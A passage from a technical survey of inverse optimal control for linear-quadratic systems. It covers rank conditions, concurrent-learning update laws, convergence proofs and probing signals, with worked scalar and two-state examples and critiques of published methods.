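The scalar δ is the inverse Bellman error, and the m-entry vector Δ is the control residual. Δ equals 2R̂ times the difference between the observed input and −R̂⁻¹B'Ŝx, the input that would be optimal if the guess were right. Computing either one doesn't require differentiating the measured state, because the model gives its rate of change as Ax + Bu.

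The scalar example shows why the learner needs both. At x = 1 and u = −3, the two errors are

δ = −4s + q + 9r

Δ = 2s − 6r

The guess q = 7, r = 1, s = 4 makes δ zero. Under that guess, 4 is the total cost of following u = −3x from x = 1, but a different policy would have a lower cost, and the control residual is 2. A zero inverse Bellman error therefore means only that Ŝ gives the correct cost of the observed behaviour, while the control residual tests whether that behaviour is optimal.

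Both errors are linear in the unknowns. For two states,

x'Sx = s₁₁x₁² + 2s₁₂x₁x₂ + s₂₂x₂²

which is a vector of unknown weights (s₁₁, s₁₂, s₂₂) times a vector of known features (x₁², 2x₁x₂, x₂²). The same features serve for x'Qx, and the products of the inputs serve for u'Ru. Differentiating the features leaves the weights outside, so δ and Δ are also weights times known numbers. (The general formulas of Self and colleagues put the factor 2 of the cross terms into the features and into the weights, which counts it twice. Town and colleagues keep it only in the features, and theirs is the version to implement.)

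To rule out the all-zero solution, the learner again fixes the first entry of R at a positive number and moves the terms containing that entry to the other side of the equations. In the scalar example with r = 1, setting the errors to zero gives s = 3 and q = 3 from a single data point.

For the two-state example, take x = (1, 1), where the expert applies u = −9.67 and the state changes at the rate Ax + Bu = (−16.34, 0.165). With r = 1.5, the two equations are

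−32.68s₁₁ − 32.35s₁₂ + 0.33s₂₂ + q₁₁ + 2q₁₂ + q₂₂ = −140.26

4s₁₁ + 5s₁₂ + s₂₂ = 29.01

The true weights satisfy both equations to within rounding. If the learner guessed q₂₂ = 10 instead of 11 but had everything else right, the inverse Bellman error at this point would be −1 and the control residual would still be zero.

### More equations than information

A record of N data points gives N(m + 1) equations, which the learner stacks into a linear system Σw = b, where w contains the unknown entries of S, Q and R. If Σ has full column rank, the least-squares solution is unique. Kamalapurkar requires this condition in his batch method, and so do Self and colleagues in the version of their observer that stores data.

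For a symmetric Q and R with no further restrictions, the number of unknowns is

n(n + 1) + m(m + 1)/2 − 1

and exactly optimal data can never give that many independent equations, except in the scalar case. To see why, substitute u = −Kx into the two errors:

Δ = 2(B'S − RK)x

δ = x'[(A − BK)'S + S(A − BK) + Q + K'RK]x

The control residuals constrain only the mn entries of B'S − RK, and the inverse Bellman errors constrain only the n(n + 1)/2 independent entries of the symmetric matrix in the square brackets. The rank of Σ is therefore at most mn + n(n + 1)/2, however long the record is.

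| States | Inputs | Unknowns, full Q and R | Highest possible rank | Unknowns, diagonal Q and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 17 | 15 | 11 |
| 4 | 2 | 22 | 18 | 15 |
| 12 | 4 | 165 | 126 | 93 |

With one input, the shortfall is n(n − 1)/2, so full rank requires a restricted cost for every single-input system with more than one state. The same is true of every system with several inputs. The aircraft's shortfall of 39 is the 40 free parameters of its equivalent costs minus one for the scale, which the learner has already fixed.

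Town and colleagues observe that assuming full rank amounts to assuming a unique solution. Under the definition of Self and colleagues, this assumption fails in the two-state example, which needs rank 6 but cannot reach it. Their simulation still works because it estimates only five weights, leaving out q₁₂, whose true value is zero.

A unique solution requires no more unknowns than the highest possible rank, but meeting this condition does not guarantee one. In the earlier example with A = [1 1; 0 0], a family of solutions remained even with a diagonal Q.

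Noise and extra excitation do not remove the shortfall in the two-state example. Moving along the line of equivalent costs found earlier changes neither equation at any state or input, optimal or not, because B'N = 0 removes the input from the added terms. With all six unknowns, Σ is therefore always singular, and the usual formula (Σ'Σ)⁻¹Σ'b fails. A pseudo-inverse would return the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which here has

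Q = [3.88 −3.11; −3.11 5.73]

This is a valid equivalent cost, but the choice has nothing to do with the expert. Measuring the states in different units would change which cost is chosen.

With several inputs, part of the rank shortfall arises because more than one R fits the data. These alternatives fit only if u = −Kx exactly, so small measurement errors can raise the numerical rank and produce a unique answer that depends on the errors.

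### Which data are enough

Town and colleagues give two conditions on the recorded states that let the learner draw the right conclusion from zero errors:

- the states x must span the state space;
- the products xx' must span the symmetric n × n matrices.

If the control residuals are zero and the states span the space, then B'S = RK, so the guess gives the expert's gain. If x'Mx = 0 at every data point and the products xx' span the symmetric matrices, then M = 0, so the guess satisfies the Riccati equation. The learner therefore has an equivalent cost if R̂ is invertible and the guess is admissible.

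The condition on the products implies the condition on the states. If every recorded state were orthogonal to some nonzero vector v, every product xx' would be orthogonal to vv', and the products could not span the space of symmetric matrices. The learner can check the stronger condition by writing the n(n + 1)/2 upper-triangular entries of each xx' as a column and checking that the resulting matrix has rank n(n + 1)/2.

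The two-state example needs three data points in different directions, such as (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 0). The points (2, 2) and (−1, −1) would add nothing to (1, 1), since they only rescale its equations. Three suitable points give six equations of rank 5, enough to determine a diagonal Q. If the learner calculates the inputs with the rounded gain [4.14 5.53], it gets Q = diag(2.06, 10.96). The rounding changes the first gain by 0.1 per cent but q₁₁ by nearly 3 per cent, so small errors in the data can cause much larger relative errors in Q even when the rank is sufficient.

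Town and colleagues say that it is unclear how restrictive the condition on the products is. For an undisturbed, noise-free trajectory, there is a fairly simple answer. Suppose that the closed-loop matrix A − BK has n distinct eigenvalues λᵢ with eigenvectors vᵢ, and that every mode is present in the starting state. The trajectory is then

x(t) = Σ cᵢe^(λᵢt)vᵢ

with every cᵢ non-zero, and

x(t)'Mx(t) = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼ(vᵢ'Mvⱼ)e^((λᵢ + λⱼ)t)

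Exponentials with different rates are linearly independent functions. If the sums λᵢ + λⱼ with i ≤ j are all different, this expression can vanish throughout an interval only if every vᵢ'Mvⱼ is zero. Since the eigenvectors form a basis, M must be zero. One trajectory, sampled at n(n + 1)/2 suitably chosen instants, is therefore enough.

In the two-state example, the eigenvalues are about −3.52 ± 1.34i. Their pairwise sums, −7.04 and −7.04 ± 2.68i, are all different, and every non-zero real starting state contains both modes. Any single trajectory that does not start at the target is therefore sufficient in principle.

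A system with eigenvalues −1, −2 and −3 fails the test because −1 − 3 = −2 − 2. In coordinates along its eigenvectors, z₁z₃/z₂² stays constant along each trajectory, so the state remains on a quadratic surface. Errors in the Riccati equation that vanish on that surface do not show up in the data. A second trajectory with a different value of the ratio provides the missing equation.

Even when a trajectory contains enough information in principle, that information can be hard to use because the state decays. The two-state expert needs about 2.3 seconds to turn through half a circle, and by then its state has shrunk by a factor of nearly 4,000. The coefficients of the inverse Bellman equation are quadratic in the state, so they shrink by a factor of about 15 million. As a result, the late points have almost no effect on an ordinary least-squares fit. Dividing the control-residual rows by the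 length of x and the inverse Bellman rows by its square restores the balance but magnifies the noise in small measurements.

Another remedy is to add a known signal to the expert's input, as Town and colleagues do. The learner then subtracts the signal to recover −Kx. They use 20 sinusoids for 14 unknown weights, a number chosen by analogy with results for linear regression because they have no exact rule. The signal keeps the states varied but cannot raise the rank above its upper bound. Adding it also requires access to the expert's controls, which someone only watching an aircraft does not have.

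Methods that learn without a model impose similar conditions on integrals of the data. *Inverse reinforcement learning by expert imitation for the stochastic linear-quadratic optimal control* (2024) requires the integrals of xx' to have rank n(n + 1)/2, which is the condition on the products in another form. It also requires the combined data on xx', xu' and uu' to have rank

n(n + 1)/2 + mn + m(m + 1)/2

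*Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Problem with Poisson Jumps* (2026) uses the same two counts. A trajectory with u = −Kx can't meet the larger count, because xu' then equals −xx'K'. Such methods need some data in which the input varies independently of the state.

### Kamalapurkar's batch method

So far the learner has known A and B and measured the whole state. In the 2018 method of Kamalapurkar, it knows neither matrix and measures only positions and inputs. The system has the form

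dp/dt = v, dv/dt = A₁p + A₂v + B₂u

where p contains the positions and v the velocities. Many vehicles and robot arms have this form after linearisation.

The method starts with an estimator for the dynamics and the velocities, taken from Kamalapurkar (2016), in *Online Output-Feedback Parameter and State Estimation for Second Order Linear Systems*. Integrating the second equation over a window of length T₁ and the result over a window of length T₂ gives

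p(t) − p(t − T₁) − p(t − T₂) + p(t − T₁ − T₂) = A₁F(t) + A₂G(t) + B₂U(t)

F and U are double integrals of the positions and inputs, and G is a single integral of differences between positions. The learner can calculate all three without measuring velocities or differentiating noisy signals. The equation is linear in the unknown matrices, so the learner stores several instances of it and continually adjusts its estimates to reduce the errors in those instances. An observer uses the resulting model to estimate the velocities. If the stored equations have full rank and the gains are large enough, the errors in the model and state converge exponentially to zero.

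Kamalapurkar tested the estimator on a system with two positions, two inputs and 12 unknown parameters, while a controller made the system follow a sum of four sine waves. The estimates converged when there was no noise and got worse as he raised the variance of the position noise to 0.001 and then 0.01. He chose the settings by trial and error for each noise level, lengthening the windows and, for the noisiest run, tripling the number of stored points. The convergence proof does not cover noise.

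The choice of input matters because an infinite-horizon expert's own trajectory cannot separate A from B. In the scalar example, the observations dx/dt = −2x and u = −3x fit every model dx/dt = ax + bu with a − 3b = −2. The corresponding cost ratio is

q/r = 12/b − 9

which is 3 for the true b = 1 but 15 for b = 0.5, and negative for b = 2. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* shows how a deadline can remove this ambiguity by making the gain vary. Its measure of that variation is the smallest eigenvalue of

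∫₀ᵀ (K(t) − K̄)(K(t) − K̄)' dt

where K̄ is the average gain. A constant gain makes it zero. The model-free method in *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence* (2025) assumes that a single optimal trajectory identifies the feedback law, but as the scalar example shows, knowing the feedback law is not enough to fix the cost ratio when the dynamics are unknown.

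Kamalapurkar avoids the problem by assuming that the learner already has full-rank data on the dynamics. In practice, the learner must have observed the vehicle's response to inputs other than those produced by the expert's fixed feedback law.

The second half of the method estimates the cost. The learner forms the inverse Bellman error and the control residual from its current estimates of the state and the model, fixes the first entry of R, and solves the stacked equations by least squares. R must be diagonal, but the state penalty can be any weighted sum of known functions, so it need not be quadratic. The learner approximates the value function with a separate set of features. Because early estimates of the state and the model are poor, the learner repeatedly discards all its stored data and replaces it with better data.

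Kamalapurkar proves that if the rank condition holds for each new set of data, the error in the weights eventually depends only on how well the features can represent the value function. For a quadratic cost, the features can represent the value function exactly, so the weights converge to the true ones up to scale.

Σ can reach full rank while the estimates of A and B are still changing, even if the cost is not identifiable. This happens because each row contains the model estimate from when the learner recorded it, and rows with different estimates do not share the null direction found above. The rank falls as the model converges. A learner can guard against this misleading full rank by rebuilding all the rows with its latest model before calculating the rank.

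The paper's text also mistakenly has the learner select data to maximise the condition number, which is the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. Following the text would spoil an implementation, because a high condition number means that small errors in the data can cause large errors in the solution. The algorithm printed in the paper is correct. It replaces a stored point only when the new one brings the condition number below a set fraction of its old value.

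For the simulation, Kamalapurkar used

A₁ = [1 1; 5 1], A₂ = [−1 1; 1 1], B₂ = [1 3; 0 1]

with Q = diag(1, 2, 3, 6), R = diag(20, 10) and the first entry of R known. If the features for Q are the four squares, there are 15 unknowns, and the ceiling of 18 leaves room for full rank. Including all ten products would give 21 unknowns and make it impossible. The plotted errors in the velocities, the model parameters and the cost weights all decay towards zero.

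However, the learner in this simulation started with prerecorded data for the dynamics, and at every time step it picked a random state and asked the expert for the optimal input there. Such queries easily meet the spanning conditions. The result supports the algebra and the estimator, but it is not evidence that the method can recover a cost from one decaying trajectory. The paper reports no test of the cost estimates with measurement noise.

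### Using Pontryagin's conditions instead

Pontryagin's minimum principle gives another set of equations. It replaces the value function with a costate λ(t), a vector that measures how the remaining cost would respond to a small change in the state. For the linear-quadratic problem, the first-order conditions are

dλ/dt = −A'λ − 2Qx

0 = 2Ru + B'λ

These conditions are also linear in the unknowns, but the costate λ is an unknown function of time instead of a fixed set of weights. In *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems*, Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2013) fix one cost weight and look for the remaining weights and the costate that together violate the conditions least. This minimisation is a linear-quadratic control problem with the costate's rate of change as the input, so solving it takes one Riccati differential equation and one least-squares problem.

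Johnson and colleagues compared this method with three others that repeatedly solve the forward problem for candidate costs. In 50 noise-free linear-quadratic trials with diagonal Q and R and a fixed final time, their method had an average parameter error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 0.07 to 0.70 for the others. It took 4 seconds, while the others took 68 to 280. They left open which observations make the solution unique.

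An infinite horizon simplifies matters, because the costate is then 2Sx. Substituting this into the first condition gives

S(Ax + Bu) + A'Sx + Qx = 0

This gives n equations at each instant, whereas the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation gives one. Multiplying by x' and using the control equation turns it back into the inverse Bellman equation, so the scalar version loses some of the information in each data point. With the vector version, the states only have to span the state space. Two data points are enough for the two-state example, and the system with eigenvalues −1, −2 and −3 no longer needs a second trajectory. The highest possible rank is the same for both versions, so the same costs remain equivalent.

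In discrete time, *Online Inverse Optimal Control for Control-Constrained Discrete-Time Systems* (Molloy, Ford and Perez, 2020) calculates each costate from the one before, so the only unknowns are the cost weights and the initial costate. Their number does not grow with the length of the observed trajectory, and the learner does not have to know whether the horizon is finite. The recursion requires an invertible state-transition matrix, which a sampled continuous linear system always has.

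The method also works when the input is limited. While an input is at its limit, the control equation need not hold, so the learner omits that equation but continues to update the costate. In a simulation of aircraft pitch control with five unknown diagonal weights, the inputs were at their limits from step 6 to step 33, and Molloy and colleagues recovered the correct weights from step 35 onwards.

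## Learning the cost online from stored data

An online learner has to estimate the cost while the expert is still acting. Town and colleagues describe online methods as making a single pass over one continuous trajectory, whereas many other methods need several demonstrations or repeated passes over the same one. The dissertation *On model-based online inverse reinforcement learning* justifies this restriction on the grounds that offline methods suit only repetitive tasks in unchanging environments.

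The two-state example shows how little time the learner may have to collect useful data. The closed-loop eigenvalues are about −3.52 ± 1.34i, so roughly 3 per cent of the state is left after one second and 0.1 per cent after two. If the expert starts one unit from its target and the sensors are accurate to 0.01, the state drops below the sensor error after about 1.3 seconds. A learner still estimating the expert's velocity or dynamics by then has missed most of the evidence and cannot get a second demonstration.

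### Why the current measurement is not enough

The simplest online method changes the weights a little at every instant so as to reduce the current inverse Bellman error. Let w be the vector of unknown weights, ŵ the learner's estimate, and σ the vector of known coefficients that multiply the weights. With the first entry of R fixed at r₁₁, the error is δ = σ'ŵ + r₁₁u₁², and the gradient update is

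dŵ/dt = −γσδ

where γ is a positive learning rate. The true weights make δ zero, so the estimation error w̃ = w − ŵ obeys

dw̃/dt = −γσσ'w̃

At any instant, this corrects only the part of the error that lies along σ. Removing all of the error requires σ to keep turning through every direction in the space of weights without becoming too small.

Persistent excitation makes this precise. The signal σ is persistently exciting if there are positive constants T, a and b, the same for all times t, such that

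aI ≤ ∫ₜᵗ⁺ᵀ σσ' dτ ≤ bI

The gradient update then converges exponentially to the true weights. But the trajectory of an infinite-horizon expert cannot meet this condition on its own. The expert's feedback drives the state to zero, and because σ is quadratic in the state and input, the integral over a window of fixed length also shrinks to zero.

The scalar example gives the size of the loss. Suppose that the learner already knows s = 3 and r = 1 and needs only q. The inverse Bellman error is then x²(q̂ − 3), so the error in q̂ shrinks at the rate γx⁴. Since x = x₀e⁻²ᵗ, the fraction of the initial error that remains after an unlimited time is

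exp(−γx₀⁴/8)

With a learning rate of γ = 1 and an expert that starts from x₀ = 1, the learner never removes more than 12 per cent of its error. Removing 99 per cent would require γ = 37, or about 590 if the expert started from x₀ = 0.5. Learning rates that high would also amplify any measurement noise.

Engineers usually obtain persistent excitation by adding a signal to the input. *Online Approximate Optimal Station Keeping of a Marine Craft* (2017) notes that this pushes the vehicle away from where it should be. Self and colleagues' *Model-based inverse reinforcement learning for deterministic systems* (2022) adds that persistent excitation is hard to guarantee beforehand or check during a run because σ is nonlinear in the state and input.

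### Reusing recorded data

Concurrent learning avoids the problem by continuing to learn from old measurements. It comes from adaptive control, where a controller learns the dynamics of the system it controls. *Integral Concurrent Learning* (2015), which presents a variant that needs no measured derivatives, cites flight tests by Girish Chowdhary and Eric Johnson. *Observer-Side Parameter Estimation For Adaptive Control* (2017) describes the method as adding to the usual update a term that performs iterative linear regression on a history stack, a small set of recorded data points. With suitable data, the errors converge exponentially without persistent excitation.

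*Concurrent learning-based approximate optimal regulation* (2013) later applied the method to optimal control, with a controller that uses recorded states and inputs to learn the dynamics while it searches for an optimal policy. Self and colleagues apply the same idea to the inverse problem. Their learner stores N pairs of estimated states and observed inputs and writes the inverse Bellman error and control residual for each pair as rows of the linear system Σ̂w = b. The hat on Σ̂ indicates that the rows depend on the learner's estimates of the state and the dynamics.

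The update law works on all the rows at once:

dŵ/dt = αΓΣ̂'(b − Σ̂ŵ)

dΓ/dt = βΓ − αΓΣ̂'Σ̂Γ

The bracket in the first equation measures how badly the current weights fit the stored data, and α is a constant learning rate. Γ is a gain matrix that starts positive definite. In the second equation, informative data reduce the gain, while the forgetting factor β, a positive constant, raises it again. Without β, the gain would eventually fall to zero and the learner would stop responding to new data.

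While the stack is fixed and its data are exact, these equations have a simple solution. If Γ starts as γI, then along an eigenvector of Σ̂'Σ̂ with eigenvalue λ, the fraction of the initial error left at time t is

1 / (1 + (αγλ/β)(e^(βt) − 1))

After a delay, the error falls as e^(−βt) in every direction. A small eigenvalue makes the delay longer. With a constant gain, the error would fall as e^(−αγλt), so it would always fall slowly in the direction with the smallest eigenvalue.

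In the scalar example, a single data point at x = 1 gives the rows (−4, 1) and (2, 0) for the unknowns (s, q). The eigenvalues of Σ̂'Σ̂ are 20.8 and 0.19. With α = γ = 1, a constant gain takes 24 seconds to remove 99 per cent of the error in the weaker direction, while a forgetting factor of 0.5 reduces this to 11 seconds. The expert comes to rest long before then, but the stored point remains just as useful. The learner can raise α to finish sooner.

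It could also solve the stacked equations by least squares in one step, as in Kamalapurkar's batch method. For a fixed stack, the update law converges to the same least-squares solution, whatever the values of α and β. But the gradual update has the advantage of changing the estimate smoothly when the stack changes, whereas the batch solution jumps.

### Choosing and replacing the data

A stack has room for a limited number of points, so the learner has to choose among them. Self and colleagues use the smallest eigenvalue of Σ̂'Σ̂, which measures how well the data determine the least certain combination of weights. Once the stack is full, the learner tries the new point in place of each old one in turn and finds the replacement that raises the smallest eigenvalue the most. It makes that replacement only if

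(old smallest eigenvalue) < ψ × (new smallest eigenvalue)

where ψ is a threshold between 0 and 1. A lower ψ demands a larger improvement.

Kamalapurkar's 2018 method uses the condition number instead, and the two rules can select quite different data. Suppose the scalar expert starts from x = 2 and the learner may keep one point. The eigenvalue rule selects the starting point, where the smallest eigenvalue is highest, at 0.89. The condition-number rule selects the point 0.7 seconds later, where the condition number of Σ̂'Σ̂ is lowest but x has fallen to 0.49 and the smallest eigenvalue to 0.03. With a fixed sensor error, the first point determines the expert's gain about four times as accurately, so the eigenvalue rule works better here. Both rules depend on the units of the states and weights, so the learner should first scale these sensibly.

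The eigenvalue rule does not test whether a point is correct, and the learner's estimates of the state and the dynamics are usually poor at the start of a run. If the scalar expert is at x = 1 and applies u = −3, but the learner estimates x = 1.1, the stored equations give s = 2.73 and q = 1.98. This 10 per cent error in one stored state reduces the inferred q by a third for as long as the point stays in the stack.

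Self and colleagues therefore keep two stacks. The update law uses the active stack, which stays fixed, while the learner fills a second, transient stack with newer data according to the eigenvalue rule. The transient stack replaces the active one, and the learner starts filling an empty stack again, when two conditions hold:

- the smallest eigenvalue of the new data is at least ξ times the highest value reached so far, where ξ is a threshold between 0 and 1;
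- at least τ seconds, the dwell time, have passed since the last replacement.

The dwell time prevents rapid switching between stacks. (In the printed algorithm, the eigenvalue test refers to Σ̂, which elsewhere belongs to the active stack. The accompanying text applies the test to the transient stack, and an implementation should do the same. Otherwise a good active stack could trigger its own replacement by worse data.)

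Replacement works well when new data are as informative as old data, but an undisturbed expert does not provide such data. In the scalar example, the smallest eigenvalue for a point recorded at x = 1 is about 600 times that for a point recorded one second later. With ξ above 0.002, the learner would keep the first point along with any error in it. With a lower ξ, it would replace that point with one that has a better state estimate but a much weaker signal. In a simulation without noise, the replacement can still help if the estimation errors shrink faster than the state, but with real sensors it soon stops helping.

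Stored data also make it harder to track changes in the expert's objective, which was one reason for learning online. Suppose that the scalar expert switches from q = 3 to q = 8 when x has reached 0.1. The old point at x = 1 has a smallest eigenvalue 2,000 times that of the new data, so the selection rule keeps it and the learner continues to estimate q = 3. The update law assumes a constant cost, so if the objective may change, the learner should also compute the errors for the latest measurement and discard the stack if those errors stay large.

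### What the convergence proof establishes

The proof by Self and colleagues covers nonlinear systems as well as linear ones. It takes as given a separate estimator for the state and the dynamics, whose errors decay to within fixed limits. These errors mean that even the true weights do not quite satisfy the stored equations. If d is the amount by which they fail, so that b = Σ̂w + d, the estimation error obeys

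dw̃/dt = −αΓΣ̂'(Σ̂w̃ + d)

The proof follows the quantity

U = ½w̃'Γ⁻¹w̃

which is positive unless the weights are correct. A function like this, whose decrease shows that a system is converging, is a Lyapunov function. Differentiating U and inserting the two update equations gives

dU/dt = −½α‖Σ̂w̃‖² − ½βw̃'Γ⁻¹w̃ − αw̃'Σ̂'d

The first two terms reduce U, and only the third can increase it. Suppose that the smallest eigenvalue of Σ̂'Σ̂ never falls below λ and the largest eigenvalue of Γ never exceeds g. Then

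dU/dt ≤ −½(αλ + β/g)‖w̃‖² + α‖w̃‖ ‖Σ̂‖ ‖d‖

For large errors the squared term dominates, so U must fall whenever

‖w̃‖ > 2α‖Σ̂‖ ‖d‖ / (αλ + β/g)

Self and colleagues double this radius, which guarantees a definite rate of decrease outside the larger radius. U and w̃ remain continuous when the learner replaces a stack, so the same function can be used before and after the replacement. The error is thus ultimately bounded, meaning it enters a neighbourhood of zero and stays there.

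More informative data raise λ, which speeds up the guaranteed convergence and shrinks the neighbourhood. The bound is conservative, because for a fixed stack the update converges to the least-squares solution, where the error has norm at most ‖d‖/√λ.

The size of d depends on the largest errors in the stored state and model estimates, and on how well the chosen features can represent the cost and value function. In the linear-quadratic problem, quadratic features represent both exactly. Whether the remaining error vanishes then depends on how long the expert's behaviour stays informative. Self and colleagues define this in two ways.

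The data are finitely informative if some set of recording times gives a stack of full rank, with the smallest eigenvalue of Σ̂'Σ̂ above a positive threshold. The theorem then guarantees an ultimately bounded error. After some time the learner finds no acceptable replacement for its stack, and the state and model errors in that stack are permanent. If the learner measures the state exactly and knows the dynamics from the start, the stack has no such errors, and in the linear-quadratic problem finitely informative data are enough for the weights to converge to the true ones.

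The data are persistently informative if such a set of times exists after every time T. The learner can then keep replacing its data indefinitely, and the bound shrinks until it depends only on the accuracy of the features and the final accuracy of the state and model estimates. If the features are exact and those estimates converge to the truth, the error in the weights goes to zero.

The positive threshold matters in these definitions. In the scalar example, Σ̂ has full rank at every nonzero x, so the decaying trajectory would count as persistently informative under a rank test alone. But the smallest eigenvalue of Σ̂ tends to zero along this trajectory, so it eventually falls below any fixed positive threshold.

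Both definitions require full rank, so the theorem applies only if the cost is unique up to scale, as Self and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. If the learner estimates all six weights in the two-state example, Σ̂'Σ̂ has a zero eigenvalue along the line of equivalent costs. Data never reduce the gain in that direction, so the forgetting factor makes it grow as e^(βt). With β = 0.2, the gain would be 22,000 times its initial value after 50 seconds, and small errors in new data could change the estimate greatly. A growing gain Γ is therefore a useful warning that the problem has more than one solution or that the data are still insufficient.

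### Learning the policy first

When the expert comes to rest before the learner has good enough estimates of the state and dynamics, the learner can still make use of the expert's policy. Self, Mahmud and colleagues, in *Online inverse reinforcement learning with limited data* (2020), introduced a feedback-driven method on this basis, and the 2022 paper extends it to experts whose full state the learner cannot measure. It runs in three stages, all at the same time:

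1. The learner stores observed states and inputs in a separate history stack and uses an update law of the same form as before to estimate the policy. For a linear system, this means estimating K.
2. It invents states xᵢ and calculates the input ûᵢ = −K̂xᵢ that the estimated policy would apply at each of them.
3. It builds the rows of Σ̂ from these invented pairs and its latest model, and updates the cost weights as in the direct method.

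Unlike in Kamalapurkar's simulation, the learner does not have to ask the expert for the right input at these states.

The policy is easier to learn than the cost. In the two-state example, it takes two data points instead of three. The equations for K are also linear in the state, so they stay informative for longer as the state shrinks. In the scalar example, the eigenvalue that governs the estimate of k falls as x², while the smallest eigenvalue for the cost falls as x⁴ once x is small. For an expert that drives its state to zero, the regression for K does not involve A or B, so the learner can complete it before learning the dynamics.

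Self and colleagues tested the method on an expert that follows a moving target. The system and the target obey

dx/dt = [0 1; −0.5 −0.5]x + [0; 1]u

dx_d/dt = [0 1; −2 0]x_d

and the learner does not know the two entries of −0.5. An expert that follows a target for ever needs a non-zero input for ever, which would make the usual cost infinite. The cost in this experiment therefore penalises the tracking error e = x − x_d and the extra input μ = u − u_d, where u_d is the steady input that keeps the system on target:

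J = ∫₀^∞ (e'Qe + 50μ²) dt, with Q = diag(1.1, 3)

These weights penalize effort heavily, so the optimal policy has small gains, μ = −0.0215e₁ − 0.0942e₂. The tracking error would decay at a rate of 0.25 with no extra input, and the expert raises this only to 0.30.

Both components of the error are close to zero within 20 seconds. The direct method still has large errors in the cost weights at the end of the 50-second simulation. The feedback-driven method, which queries its estimated policy at random errors between −5 and 5, converges to the true weights. Self and colleagues attribute the direct method's failure to a lack of information in the recorded data, and call this explanation heuristic.

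The figures suggest a more specific cause. The learner can calculate μ only by subtracting u_d from the observed input, and u_d = −1.5x_d₁ + 0.5x_d₂ depends on the unknown dynamics. (Both signs are reversed in the 2022 paper but correct in the 2020 version.) An error of 0.02 in the first unknown entry changes the calculated μ by 0.02x_d₁, about as much as the expert's entire response to a position error as large as x_d₁. The early data are therefore of little use until the model is accurate, and by then much of the tracking error has disappeared.

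The 2020 experiment, with Q equal to the identity and R = 10, supports this reading. The feedback-driven version converged, but the direct estimates hardly moved. Self and colleagues explain that by the time the learner had purged the data with poor model estimates, the tracking errors were already close to zero. Neither experiment includes measurement noise or tests the obvious alternative of storing the raw measurements and recalculating the rows of Σ̂ whenever the model improves. When the learner can measure the state, as in the 2020 experiment, this would let the direct method keep its early data.

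In a linear system, the invented data contain no information about the expert beyond K̂. Every invented pair satisfies û = −K̂x, so the stacked equations express only the requirement that some cost makes K̂ optimal. The learner could solve the same requirement directly, as in the two-step method that estimates K and then looks for a cost. In the tracking experiment, for example, the conditions for a diagonal Q reduce to

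q₁₁ = 50(k₁² + k₁)

q₂₂ = 50(k₂² + k₂ − 2k₁)

which give 1.10 and 3.00 for the expert's gain. The invented states improve the conditioning of the equations because the learner can make them large and spread them evenly. They do not raise the maximum rank or remove an error in K̂.

Such an error can be harder to notice when the learner uses invented data. In the two-state example, suppose the learner estimates K as [4.18 5.53] instead of [4.14 5.53]. Data invented from this estimate fit Q = diag(2.62, 10.45) with every inverse Bellman error and control residual equal to zero, even though the 1 per cent error in one entry of the gain has raised q₁₁ by about 30 per cent. The learner should therefore also calculate the errors on the expert's real data, where a wrong K̂ leaves a mismatch. For nonlinear systems, the estimated policy may also be wrong in regions that the expert never visited.

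The feedback-driven method still solves for all the cost weights together, so it needs a unique cost. In *Data-Driven Inverse Optimal Control for Continuous-Time Nonlinear Systems*, Jabbari Asl and Uchibe (2025) point out that the requirement for finitely informative data can fail for linear systems whose weight matrices are not diagonal, as it does in the two-state example with a full Q. Their learner instead finds the unknowns in two steps. It first adjusts R and the value function until the resulting policy matches the expert's inputs, then uses the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation to find Q.

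With S and R fixed, a linear system has n(n + 1)/2 unknowns left in Q and the same number of independent equations, so the second stage has a unique solution. But several choices of S may fit the policy in the first stage, and the learner uses whichever one it reaches. If the resulting Q is not positive semidefinite, the learner starts again from a new guess. The model-free version also requires the learner to run its own system and solve one forward problem at the start. If the learner knows how the input affects the state, it needs only the expert's data.

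### Adding a probing signal to the expert's input

Many simulations of online methods avoid the shortage of information by having the expert apply u = −Kx + v, where v is a known signal like the one Town and colleagues added. The nonlinear test in which the direct method of 2022 succeeded used such a signal, with components as large as 15.

Self and colleagues do the same in the original simulation of the two-state example, where the signal is

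v = 5 sin t + 18 cos 0.4t + 36 sin 2t + 0.5 cos 3t

The third component alone makes both states swing by more than 10 units in each direction for as long as it lasts. An undisturbed expert starting from (1, 1) would be within 0.1 of its target after about a second. Nearly all the simulation data therefore come from the expert's reaction to the probing signal rather than from its original task.

The identity that gave the price of departing from the optimal policy also gives the price of probing. Since u + Kx = v, the signal adds Rv² to the running cost, which averages

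1.5 × (5² + 18² + 36² + 0.5²)/2 ≈ 1,230

per second. The whole undisturbed task from (1, 1) costs the expert 14.63. No expert that minimises this cost would add such a signal voluntarily, so someone else has to inject it.

A researcher can do this in a laboratory. In a flight simulator, for example, software could add a known signal between the pilot's stick and the simulated aircraft. The learner still has to assume that the pilot responds to the disturbed state with the usual feedback. A pilot who notices a regular oscillation may start to anticipate it, and then the input is no longer −Kx + v with the original K. An outside observer without access to the controls cannot add a signal and would not know one that was already there.

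Without knowledge of the signal, the learner can reach a badly wrong conclusion from data that look perfect. If v = 36 sin 2t and the initial transient has died away, the total input in the two-state example fits

u = −1.57x₁ − 1.70x₂

exactly. This gain would leave the state oscillating for ever, so no cost that penalises both states can explain it. The expert's actual gain is [4.14 5.53].

With known dynamics and a diagonal Q, the calculation for the two-state system works without probing, though probing makes it more robust. If the dynamics are unknown, the learner needs some input that is not pure feedback. *Data-Driven Continuous-Time LQR* (Gießler, Thömmes and Hohmann, 2026) integrates the inputs and states over short intervals, stacks them in one matrix, and requires that matrix to have rank n + m. Data from an undisturbed expert gives a rank of at most n, so for the two-state system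 the rank is at most 2, and the method needs 3.

The dynamics do not depend on the expert's objective, so the learner may be able to obtain data on them separately. *Online Approximate Optimal Station Keeping of a Marine Craft* proposes collecting such data in a pool before the vehicle has to work in a current. Data on the cost have to come from the expert, and Town and colleagues caution that no one can guarantee in advance that these data will be rich enough. They recommend checking the conditions during the run.

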